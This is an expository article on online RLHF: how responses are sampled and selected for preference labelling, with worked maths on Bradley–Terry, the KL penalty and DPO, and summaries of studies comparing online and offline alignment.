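# Choosing which responses to generate and label in online RLHF

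## How online RLHF collects feedback, and the choice it leaves open

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a training algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce responses like it. Developers usually apply RLHF after training the model on a large body of text and then on example answers (supervised fine-tuning).

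*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons: people struggle to score a single response accurately and find it easier to choose between two. But a comparison carries little information. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the winner is often only better than the response shown next to it, and that both may be wrong.

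In online RLHF, the developer collects labels while the model trains, and so must repeatedly decide which responses to generate and which of them are worth labelling. Labelling is expensive. Lambert treats a contract of about 500,000 dollars as one of the smaller ones.

### One turn of the loop

The model in training is called the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that maps situations to actions. For a language model, the policy $\pi$ is a probability distribution over responses, where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$. One turn of the loop runs as follows.

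1. Draw a prompt from a collection.
2. Generate two or more responses to it. These are the *candidates*.
3. Pick two candidates. Together with the prompt they form a *query*.
4. Send the query to a labeller, who says which response is better.
5. Use the label to update the policy, or a separate model that predicts labels, or both.
6. Start again with the updated model.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, ran this loop at Google DeepMind on a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. In the simplest online version, their program took 64 prompts at a time, generated sixteen candidates for each, and sent two of them, picked at random, for a label. It then adjusted the models before taking the next 64 prompts. All the labels came from a *simulated labeller*, a larger model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human judgements, so no people labelled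 responses during the experiment. The simulated labeller computed the probability that a person would prefer one response to the other, and the preferred response was drawn at random according to that probability. Dong and colleagues also used a stand-in for human labellers, because open-source groups can seldom afford to pay people.

### From a label to a reward

A label records only that one response beat another. To train on it, most methods assume that every response has a hidden numerical quality, its *reward*, and that the rewards of two responses fix how often a labeller would prefer each. The standard form of this assumption is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

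$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two responses have rewards 2 and 1, the difference is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the labeller would prefer the higher-reward response in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Rewards of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

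Nobody observes the true rewards, so developers train a *reward model*, usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces a single score. For each labelled pair, with $y^+$ the winner and $y^-$ the loser, training lowers the loss $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$. This loss is about 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner at 2 and the loser at 1, and about 1.31 if those scores are reversed. Over many pairs, training moves the scores towards values that make the observed labels likely.

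The Bradley–Terry model is convenient, but it implies that anyone who tends to prefer A to B and B to C also tends to prefer A to C. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that human choices break this rule, particularly when a dataset combines labels from different groups. The paper adds that reward models fitted this way predict only about 70% of labels correctly. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because under Bradley–Terry even a perfect reward model would mispredict about 27% of labels on pairs whose rewards differ by 1.

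### The price of moving away from the start

With a reward model in hand, a developer could simply push the policy towards the highest score. This tends to go wrong, because the reward model is accurate mainly on responses like those it has seen labels for, and a policy under heavy optimisation drifts towards responses it scores too highly. The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and to charge the policy for diverging from it. The policy that training looks for is the one that maximises

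$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The outer average $\mathbb{E}_x$ is over prompts. Inside it, the first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy generates for a prompt. The second is the *KL penalty*, which is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. This divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

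Ye and colleagues give two more reasons for the penalty. Labellers make mistakes when short of time or attention, so their labels should not be trusted completely, and the penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single response per prompt. The reference policy can change during training. Asghari and colleagues, for example, pull the policy towards a moving average of its own recent parameters.

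This objective has an exact solution, which shows how much depends on $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Each response's probability under the best policy is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by an exponential of its reward, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. For the earlier responses with rewards 2 and 1, the odds of the better response against the worse rise by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, at $\beta=1$, and by a factor of $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000, at $\beta=0.1$. $Z(x)$ can't be computed directly because it is a sum over every possible response, so the formula alone doesn't give a practical way to compute these probabilities.

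### Training on pairs without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned that formula into a training method, usually known as DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the algebra. Solve the equation above for the reward, and it becomes

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same in both and drops out. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the policy, the reference policy and the labelled pairs:

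$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each logarithm measures how far the policy has raised or lowered the probability of a response relative to the reference policy. Multiplied by $\beta$, it acts as a reward and is called the implicit reward. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the policy then doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, with $\beta=0.1$, the term inside $\sigma$ becomes about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the policy must move from the reference policy before the loss flattens out, which is how the KL penalty appears in this loss.

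Only responses from labelled pairs appear in this loss. The policy may generalise from them to other responses, but it gets no direct evidence about responses outside those pairs. A reward model has the same limitation. So the choice of pairs determines where in the space of responses the labels can correct errors.

### Offline, iterative and online collection

Developers differ in how often they collect labels. In *offline* RLHF, they collect all the labels before training. In *iterative* RLHF, they collect a large batch of labels, train the policy, generate new responses with the improved policy, and repeat. In fully *online* RLHF, they update the policy after every small batch of labels, or even after every pair.

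In the experiment by Asghari and colleagues, the offline version drew every response from the initial model. The periodic version, which is iterative in the sense used here, kept each policy for 400 batches of 64 prompts, or 25,600 labels, while the online version updated its policy after every batch. Dong and colleagues used three iterations of 20,000 prompts each. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) likewise distinguish iterative DPO, which collects a large batch of pairs from each policy, from online DPO, which collects a single pair from each.

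Still, people use the word *online* loosely. Dong and colleagues call their three-round scheme "online iterative", and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses *online* for any setting where developers can collect more preference data adaptively. Commercial practice is closer to iterative training. Lambert describes human labels arriving in weekly batches over about six weeks, and according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams rarely go through the pipeline only once. People also use *on-policy* loosely. Strictly, it means that the current policy generated the response, but Lambert notes that people also apply it to preference data when the responses come from a closely related model, such as the previous checkpoint.

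The argument for collecting more labels during training is that a fixed dataset contains responses some earlier model was likely to produce, and the trained policy may soon produce very different ones. Ye and colleagues used responses from a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model to train a two-billion-parameter one, and found an average KL divergence of 456 between the two models. They also cite an earlier RLHF run in which the policy came to give its responses, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 72 billion) times the probability that the initial model gave them. Labels on the initial model's responses can hardly cover what such a different policy produces, and several experiments have found that fresh responses help.

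### Three decisions inside the loop

Online RLHF involves three decisions that a developer can make separately, though descriptions often combine them. The first is the *sampler*, the distribution that candidate responses come from, which could be the current policy, the same model at a higher temperature (a setting that makes its output more random), an older checkpoint, or a different model. The second is the *selection rule*, which picks a pair of those candidates for the labeller. The third is which pairs to train the policy on. These can differ from the pairs sent to the labeller.

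*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) separates the steps. The program generates several candidates per prompt from the current policy, a selection rule chooses some of the possible pairs, a judge labels those pairs, and DPO trains on exactly those pairs. Changing the selection rule does not change the sampler, so any difference in the outcome is easy to trace to the rule.

The online algorithm of Asghari and colleagues makes all three decisions differently. The sampler is the current policy, restricted at each word-piece to its five most probable continuations. The selection rule picks two of the sixteen candidates at random for the labeller to compare. Besides this queried pair, the policy trains on a pair made of the candidates with the highest and lowest estimated reward. The algorithm then draws 64 new prompts, generates sixteen responses to each, and forms two more such pairs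 per prompt without asking the labeller. About three in four of the distinct pairs used in each policy update have no label. Even the queried pair affects the policy only through the reward model's estimate of which response should win. A second version of the algorithm keeps the same sampler but replaces the random selection with a rule based on uncertainty.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) goes further and decides for each prompt whether to ask for a label at all. The policy generates twenty candidates. If several reward estimates disagree about which candidate is best, AERO sends a pair to the labeller and trains both the reward model and the policy on the answer. If they mostly agree, AERO uses the reward estimates to label a pair and trains only the policy on it, because training the reward model on its own guesses would gradually corrupt it. The rules for choosing the pair are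 nearly opposite in the two cases. AERO sends the labeller a pair on which the estimates differ, but when it supplies the label itself, it chooses the pair whose label it can predict most confidently.

Dong and colleagues selected and labelled each pair in a single step. They had a reward model rank the candidates for each prompt, then trained on the best against the worst. This is sensible when a reward model stands in for human labellers and scoring takes little compute, but it saves no labels because the model judges every candidate. With human labellers, the developer would need another model to find the likely best and worst responses, and would then have to pay people to compare them.

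The decisions also affect each other over time. Changing the training loss changes the policy and, when the policy is the sampler, the next round's candidates. Xie and colleagues deliberately use this effect by adding an exploration term to the DPO loss.

A developer with a finished offline dataset can no longer choose the sampler or the selection rule. The developer can still drop or reweight pairs, but cannot generate new responses or obtain new judgements. Rafailov and colleagues present the original DPO's lack of sampling during fine-tuning as an advantage. Whoever built the dataset did choose a sampler and pairs, but without knowing what the policy would later get wrong. When labels arrive during training, both choices can depend on everything learned so far. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) falls between these cases. It builds a dataset rather than a policy, but it picks each pair from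 a pool of responses using quality estimates that it updates as labels come in, so its selection rule matters as well.

### What a good choice is good for

Whether a query was well chosen depends on who reads the responses. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separates two situations. In a live product, users label the responses, so each poor response they see counts as a loss. The measure here is *regret*, which is the reward of the best possible response minus the average reward of the two responses shown, summed over all queries. If the best response to a prompt has reward 3 and the user sees responses with rewards 2 and 1, that query adds 1.5 to the regret.

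Paid labellers do not mind bad responses, so the developer can focus on the quality of the final policy for a given number of labels. A strange or weak response may be worth showing if its label is informative. Liu and colleagues explain that an algorithm with low regret can need many labels to reach a good policy, because it may keep choosing responses it already rates highly and leave better ones untried. The distinction between regret and final policy quality matters when reading the theory because some papers, such as *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), measure performance by a form of regret.

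How much developers learn from a label depends on why its outcome is uncertain. Suppose the predicted chance that response A beats response B is 0.5. The two may be equally good, in which case labellers would keep splitting evenly however many of them answered. Or half of the reward models that fit the existing labels may predict 0.9 and the other half 0.1, in which case more labels would show which half is right. Uncertainty that more labels can remove is called *epistemic uncertainty*. Developers commonly estimate it with an ensemble, which is several reward estimates trained on the same labels.

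The search for informative queries is as old as the method. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original formulation of RLHF already chose the comparisons on which an ensemble disagreed most. For language models, researchers have since developed five main answers to the question of what to generate and what to label:

- Sample both responses from the current policy and label whatever comes out.
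- Draw the two responses from different sources, such as two checkpoints, two temperatures, or the current policy and the reference policy.
- Add a term to the training objective that rewards the policy for exploring, so that its later candidates reach beyond what the labels already cover.
- Generate several candidates and query the pair with the greatest epistemic uncertainty about which response is better.
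- Generate several candidates and query the pair with the widest *reward gap*, the difference between their predicted rewards.

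## Sampling both responses from the current model

The simplest way to make a query is to sample two responses to a prompt from the current policy and send both to a labeller. The other four approaches each change part of this procedure, so it is the baseline for all of them.

The main advantage of sampling both responses from the current model is that responses get labelled in proportion to how often the model produces them. The model could produce an astronomical number of responses to a prompt, but it gives most of its probability to a tiny fraction of them, and those are the ones users will read. Labellers will soon see a fault that appears in one response out of three, and will use almost no labels on one that appears once in a million.

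Fresh labels also correct the reward model where its errors matter most. Suppose the reward model overrates confident answers, scoring a confident wrong answer 4 and a hesitant correct one 2. Training pushes the policy towards confident answers, so more of them appear among the next candidates, and labellers begin to reject them. If a labeller prefers the hesitant answer, the loss on this pair is 2.13, compared with 0.13 if the labeller had agreed with the reward model, and the gradient with respect to the score gap is about seven times as large. Nobody has to know in advance what the reward model gets wrong, because training the policy makes overrated responses more common among the candidates to be labelled.

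Sampling both responses from the current model doesn't require an ensemble, a second policy or any scoring of candidates. With DPO as the training loss, it doesn't require a reward model either.

### Making the two responses differ

If the two responses are identical, the labeller has nothing to compare and the policy learns nothing from the label. How much two samples differ depends partly on the prompt and partly on decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text.

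A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. *Temperature* changes the probabilities before each draw. At temperature $T$, token $i$ with probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution, temperatures below 1 sharpen it, and as $T$ approaches zero the model always picks the most probable token. If a policy has two ways of answering a prompt, chooses between them with its first token, and picks one of them 90% of the time at $T=1$, the chance that two samples take different approaches is $2\times0.9\times0.1$, or 18%. Other temperatures change that figure as follows.

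| Setting | Chance of the first approach | Chance that the two responses differ in approach |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 98.8% | 2.4% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 92.0% | 14.7% |
| Temperature 1 | 90% | 18% |
| Temperature 2 | 75% | 37.5% |
| Most probable token only | 100% | 0% |
| One response from an older snapshot | 90% now, 60% then | 42% |

In real responses, the approach depends on more than one token, and temperature affects every token. A high temperature therefore produces odd words and mistakes along with new approaches, and the model may learn little from a label on such a pair except that text with these flaws is worse.

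*Top-k sampling* limits that damage by allowing only the $k$ most probable tokens at each step. If the tokens outside the top five have a combined probability of 5% at every step, an unrestricted response of 200 tokens will contain about ten of them. Setting $k = 5$ excludes these tokens, which keeps responses readable at higher temperatures. But the model can then never produce a response that needs a token outside the top five, even once.

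Increasing the *number of candidates* changes the query only if a selection rule uses the extra ones. Drawing sixteen candidates and picking two at random produces the same kind of pair as drawing only two. In the example above, two draws include the rarer approach 19% of the time and sixteen draws include it 81% of the time, so a rule that looks for contrast could find a contrasting pair far more often. Such a rule may not be worth using, though, since random choice has proved hard to beat.

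A developer can also keep several *snapshots* of the policy from different points in training and draw each response from one of them. If an older snapshot took the first approach only 60% of the time, pairing it with the current policy raises the chance that the two responses take different approaches from 18% to 42%. However, the older snapshot still makes mistakes that the current policy has stopped making, and the current policy learns less from labels on those mistakes.

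### From human labellers to AI feedback

The idea of labelling a model's own recent responses dates from the early work on RLHF for language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) considered online data collection crucial. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) regularly refreshed their models with new human comparisons. But when people provide the labels, waiting for one before every update is hardly practical.

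Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, avoided the wait for human labels by using a language model as the labeller. At each training step, the current policy generated two responses at temperature 0.9, the labeller chose between them, and a DPO-style loss updated the policy immediately. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and the labeller was PaLM 2-L, the large version. Language models tend to favour a response for its position in the prompt, so the researchers had the labeller score each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

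The experiment covered DPO and two related losses that also train directly on pairs, IPO and SLiC. It compared each with the same loss trained offline on existing human preferences. Three human raters then scored the finished models' responses.

| Task | Loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
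| Summarising Reddit posts | SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |
| Helpfulness | DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

On the summaries, offline DPO improved faster at first, then declined sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving. The online model also wrote longer responses, which raters often prefer for their length alone. Guo and colleagues therefore compared responses of similar length, and the online model still scored higher.

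These large margins don't isolate the effect of fresh responses, because the offline models learned from human labels and the online models from PaLM 2-L's labels. On summaries, with Gemini Pro as the judge, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82% of comparisons when PaLM 2-L was the labeller, but in only 47% with a smaller labeller and 36% with one the size of the policy. On this task, then, fresh responses with weak labels lost to old responses with human labels. On the helpfulness task, however, a somewhat larger policy with the weakest labeller still beat offline DPO 59% of the time.

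Another of their trials comes closer to testing fresh judgement. They trained online DPO with a reward model fitted in advance instead of the PaLM 2-L labeller. This version won fewer than 30% of comparisons against the one with live labels. They attribute this to the frozen reward model becoming less reliable as the policy's responses move away from those the reward model was trained on. PaLM 2-L may also have been the better judge from the start, and the trial doesn't separate the two explanations.

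The method used about 256,000 labels (128 pairs a step for about 2,000 steps) before the policy's behaviour changed visibly. A language model can supply that many labels, but few developers could buy as many from people.

### Why fresh responses beat a fixed dataset

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the online and offline methods the same information about preferences. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to act as the ground truth and used it to relabel four public datasets. The offline method trained a policy directly on those pairs. The online method first fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs, then used it to label new responses generated by the policy. Both methods used the IPO loss.

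Tang and colleagues compared online and offline policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model, so that neither method could do better just by moving further from that model. The best online policy beat the best offline policy on all four datasets, by a clear margin on summarisation and helpfulness and a smaller one on chat and harmlessness.

The advantage of online training evidently depends on when the policy trains on each pair, not only on the wider range of responses covered. In one experiment, every pair from an online run was saved, and the pairs were then shuffled and used to train an offline policy. In the original order, this data would have reproduced the online run step for step. After shuffling, the same prompts, responses and labels improved little on ordinary offline training, except on the chat dataset, where the result came close to that of online training. Comparing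 two of the policy's current responses gives feedback on a choice it is making now, but shuffling can give it comparisons from much later in training, between responses it doesn't yet produce.

The match doesn't have to be exact, however. Slight shuffling did no harm, and performance fell only when the order was badly disturbed. This is reassuring for anyone who collects labels in batches or samples from recent snapshots.

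Better responses didn't close the gap either. A second dataset contained responses from the final online policies, which were far stronger than whatever had written the original responses, and the ground-truth model labeled it. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting model. Data that resembled the starting policy's own output did help. Using a fixed budget of labels to compare excellent responses from another model may therefore do less good than using it to compare the mediocre ones the policy writes now.

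The experiment also showed that the smaller preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the preference model's training data. The online policies eventually began to get worse by the ground-truth measure, because they were optimising against an increasingly unreliable preference model. Fresh labels should correct this error, but the study collected none, so it doesn't show how many would be needed.

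Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a mathematical explanation of the gap. It rests on *coverage*, which measures how well the data represent the responses a policy might produce. When the labelled responses come from the reference policy, the condition is

$$\max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

If $C$ is 10, no response is more than ten times as likely under the policy $\pi$ as in the data. *Global* coverage requires this bound to hold for every possible policy, while *local* coverage requires it only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that DPO isn't guaranteed to find the best policy without global coverage, whereas a method that fits a reward model and then samples from the policy needs only local coverage.

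Suppose a dataset compares responses A and B, labellers prefer A, and the reference policy gives each a probability of almost one half. A third response, C, has a probability of one in a million and never appears in the data. One policy gives A two thirds and B one third, while another gives A 2%, B 1% and C 97%. The DPO loss is the same for both because it depends only on the ratio of A to B, which is two to one in each case. However, their KL divergences from the reference policy are 0.06 and about 13. An algorithm that samples from the second policy draws C almost every time and immediately incurs the KL penalty, whereas DPO on fixed pairs never samples from the policy.

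Correcting this fault doesn't require new labels. Song and colleagues built a hybrid method that trains with DPO on the fixed pairs and uses unlabelled samples from the policy to estimate the KL penalty. On the summarisation task, it beat plain DPO when GPT-4 judged the results, and the trained policy stayed closer to the reference policy.

A KL limit alone allows very large ratios, which weakens the guarantee for online methods. With a KL divergence of 5, a response to which the policy gives a probability of one half can be up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely under the policy as in the data. The reward model may have been trained on almost nothing like it. New labels should help, because if the labelled responses come from the current policy, that policy replaces the reference policy in the denominator and its ratio is exactly 1. The best policy may still be poorly covered.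 Song and colleagues leave methods that collect new labels to future work, so their theorems, like the experiments of Tang and colleagues, concern methods that generate new responses but rely on existing labels.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) disputes how much of the gap between offline and iterative DPO comes from sampling. It points out that the usual comparison changes two things. Iterative DPO generates new responses and uses a separate preference model to label them, while offline DPO makes the policy do both jobs. Zhang, Zhou and Cai trained both kinds of judge on the same pairs from the same starting model. The separate model estimated preference probabilities more accurately and was better at picking the best and worst of up to sixteen responses. It was also more resistant to noise, since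 it could not memorise all the labels when they were randomly flipped, whereas a policy trained as its own judge could.

They then tested an offline method that uses the separate preference model but generates no new responses. It trains the policy on the original pairs, with the preference model's estimated probabilities as targets alongside the plain labels. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the average win rate was 63.3% for ordinary DPO, 68.0% for this method and 72.7% for iterative DPO after three rounds. They describe the last two as comparable, but on these figures the preference model accounts for about half of iterative DPO's gain over ordinary DPO, and new responses account for the rest. Tang and colleagues had also found that separate preference models judge more accurately, but they saw little relation between how accurately an offline policy judges responses and how good its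 own responses are. The two findings are compatible if a policy can improve by learning from an accurate preference model without becoming an accurate judge itself.

Zhang and colleagues also tested noisy labels and found that heavy noise hurt iterative DPO more than ordinary DPO. With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO still had the higher win rate, 54% to 49%. With 45% flipped, which is close to pure noise, ordinary DPO had a win rate of 38%, while iterative DPO fell to 11%, well below its own first round. A bad preference model mislabels the policy's new responses, the policy learns from the mistakes, and the next round starts from a worse policy. Labellers who judged the new responses directly would break that cycle if their labels were more accurate than the model's.

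### Responses the policy no longer produces

Sampling from the current policy has the advantage of putting labels on responses the policy is likely to produce. The main objection is that a good response it never produces never gets a label. If the policy takes a better approach once in a thousand samples, then 20,000 queries with two responses each would include about 40 examples of it, which may be enough to reinforce it. If it takes that approach once in a million samples, the expected number is 0.04, and the approach will almost certainly stay undiscovered. Some theorists have proved that greedy sampling explores enough under a KL penalty, but developers in practice have a limited number of labels, and their policy may already produce a narrow range of responses.

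Narrowing also makes reward-model errors harder to correct. A comparison shows only how two responses differ, so it can't reveal a fault they share. If half of the policy's responses contain a fault, half of all pairs will compare a faulty response with a sound one. If the policy learns to exploit the error more fully and 95% of its responses contain the fault, fewer than one pair in ten will.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how far models narrow in practice, using Olmo 3, a family of seven-billion-parameter models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. For every prompt in fifteen tasks, they generated sixteen responses and measured how much the responses differed in meaning by averaging the distances between numerical representations of the texts. They followed two versions. The Think version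 learned first from the worked reasoning of two other models, and the Instruct version from a broader mix of sources. Both then went through DPO and a round of reinforcement learning.

| Version | Change in supervised fine-tuning | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

All figures are percentages of the diversity of the base model, which had not been trained on examples of good answers or preference labels. A third group of models, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, kept 93% of that diversity but answered far less accurately.

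By another measure, sixteen samples from the base model amounted to about 3.4 distinct responses, and sixteen from either finished model to about 1.8. On school mathematics problems, the figure was 1.3 for Think and 1.5 for Instruct. The wording often became more varied, however. In creative writing, the Think model used a much wider range of phrases than the base model, but its stories were more alike. A labeller can therefore see two responses that are worded differently but offer hardly any choice.

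Some of this narrowing is an improvement, since a model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this effect by measuring diversity among correct answers alone. On one set of programming problems, less than a tenth of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from dropping wrong solutions. The share that remained was 57% to 64% on the mathematics tasks and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Losses are harder to justify where no single answer is correct, as on questions about contested values, where the Think model lost 78% of its diversity.

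None of these models went through online RLHF, so the study doesn't measure how much further it would narrow a policy. DPO used fixed pairs, and the reinforcement learning used automatic answer checks and no KL penalty. But online RLHF usually starts from a model that has had supervised fine-tuning, and these models had already lost between 38% and 62% of their diversity by the end of that stage. The RLHF objective also gives reason to expect more narrowing, because at a small $\beta$ the best policy puts nearly all its weight on the highest-reward responses.

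Decoding settings offer a partial remedy at best. Karouzos and colleagues compared two settings on the base model, one at temperature 1 and one at 0.6, and found an 11% difference in diversity of meaning. They conclude that changes at generation time can't restore the diversity that training has removed. The test is weak because the second setting also allowed a wider choice of tokens, which works against the lower temperature, and because they ran it only on the base model.

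A stronger test comes from outside preference learning. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) had a four-billion-parameter model generate solutions to programming problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts before training, then trained it on the correct solutions. Independent samples tended to be variations on one strategy, so they also tried asking the model to list several distinct approaches and then write one solution for each. On two held-out benchmarks, they measured the average share of problems this hard for the untrained model that each trained model solved at least once in eight attempts.

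| Training data | Problems solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.9% |
| 4 independent samples per problem | 1.1% |
| 4 independent samples, temperature 1.5 | 2.1% |
| 64 independent samples | 1.8% |
| 64 independent samples, temperature 1.5 | 2.1% |
| 4 solutions from listed approaches | 7.6% |

Drawing sixteen times as many samples, raising the temperature, or doing both helped much less than asking for different approaches. Even training on the incorrect solutions from the listed approaches gave 5.4%. Raising the temperature helped more on a second task, planning the next passage of a story. At a temperature of 1.5, 5,326 of 6,295 passages had at least one reasonably useful plan, up from 1,921. Listing approaches at the same temperature did about as well.

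These results suggest that a policy can often write responses that it rarely samples. For online RLHF, a developer could ask the current policy for distinct approaches and send two of the responses to a labeller, though Gurung and colleagues did not test this with preference labels. The responses would still come from the current policy, but their probabilities would differ from those under the plain prompt. This would increase the contrast between the two responses but lose some of the match between labels and current behaviour that Tang and colleagues found so valuable.

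## Sampling the two responses from different sources

A label carries no information about qualities the two responses share, so it helps to compare responses that differ. One way to get such a pair is to ask a single policy for distinct approaches, but it is more common to draw the two responses from different distributions.

A simple reward model makes this exact. Suppose each response has $d$ measurable features, such as politeness and concision, which form a vector $\phi(x,y)$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r=\theta\cdot\phi$. The label then depends only on $\theta\cdot z$, where $z$ is the difference between the two feature vectors. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, measure how uncertain a new pair is, given the pairs already labelled, by

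$$u(z)=\sqrt{z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z},\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_i z_i z_i^{\top}$$

The sum runs over the labelled pairs, and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the matrix invertible. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and there are 99 labelled pairs that differ by one unit in politeness and not at all in concision. The uncertainty about another pair of this kind is $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.1, but the uncertainty about a pair that differs by one unit only in concision is still 1. If every response from the policy is equally concise, sampling both responses from it will never reduce this second uncertainty.

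### A second policy that explores

In each query, Xiong and colleagues pair one response from a *main agent* with one from an *enhancer*. The main agent is the policy the developer wants to end up with. After each batch of labels, it becomes the best policy under the reward model fitted to all the labels so far, with the usual KL penalty. The enhancer serves only to make the comparisons informative.

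In the ideal version, the enhancer is the policy whose average features differ from the main agent's in the most uncertain direction. It must also satisfy

$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_2\,\|\,\pi_1)\le U(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

where $\pi_1$ is the main agent, $\pi_2$ is the enhancer, and $U$ is the uncertainty about the difference between their average features, scaled by a constant. So the enhancer may move away from the main agent only as far as the information is worth. As labels accumulate, $U$ shrinks and the enhancer has to move closer. Xiong and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the best policy always lies inside this limit.

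Nothing requires the enhancer to write good responses, so in a live product it would add to the regret.

With this enhancer, one of the main agent's successive policies comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best one after roughly $d\log d$ batches. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of labels needed is at most

$$\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{B}+e^{-B}}$$

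where $B$ limits the size of the weights $\theta$. With 100 features, $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this comes to about 26 million labels. The formula is useful for how the requirement grows (twice the features, four times the labels) and useless as a shopping list.

The proof needs no starting dataset, but it assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward is exactly linear in features the developer knows. It also assumes that the developer can compute the best policy for any reward model and find the most uncertain enhancer. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that there is no formula for that uncertainty when the model is a neural network.

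A developer who already has a good offline dataset can use the reference policy as the enhancer, which is much simpler. Two responses that have each been compared with the reference policy can then be compared with each other. The guarantee for this version requires that the offline pairs already cover the difference between the best policy and the reference policy, and that there are about as many offline pairs as new labels. Xiong and colleagues consider these numbers realistic, since the developers of Meta's Llama 2 started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected 1.4 million of their own. It is harder to be confident about coverage, because checking it requires knowing the best policy.

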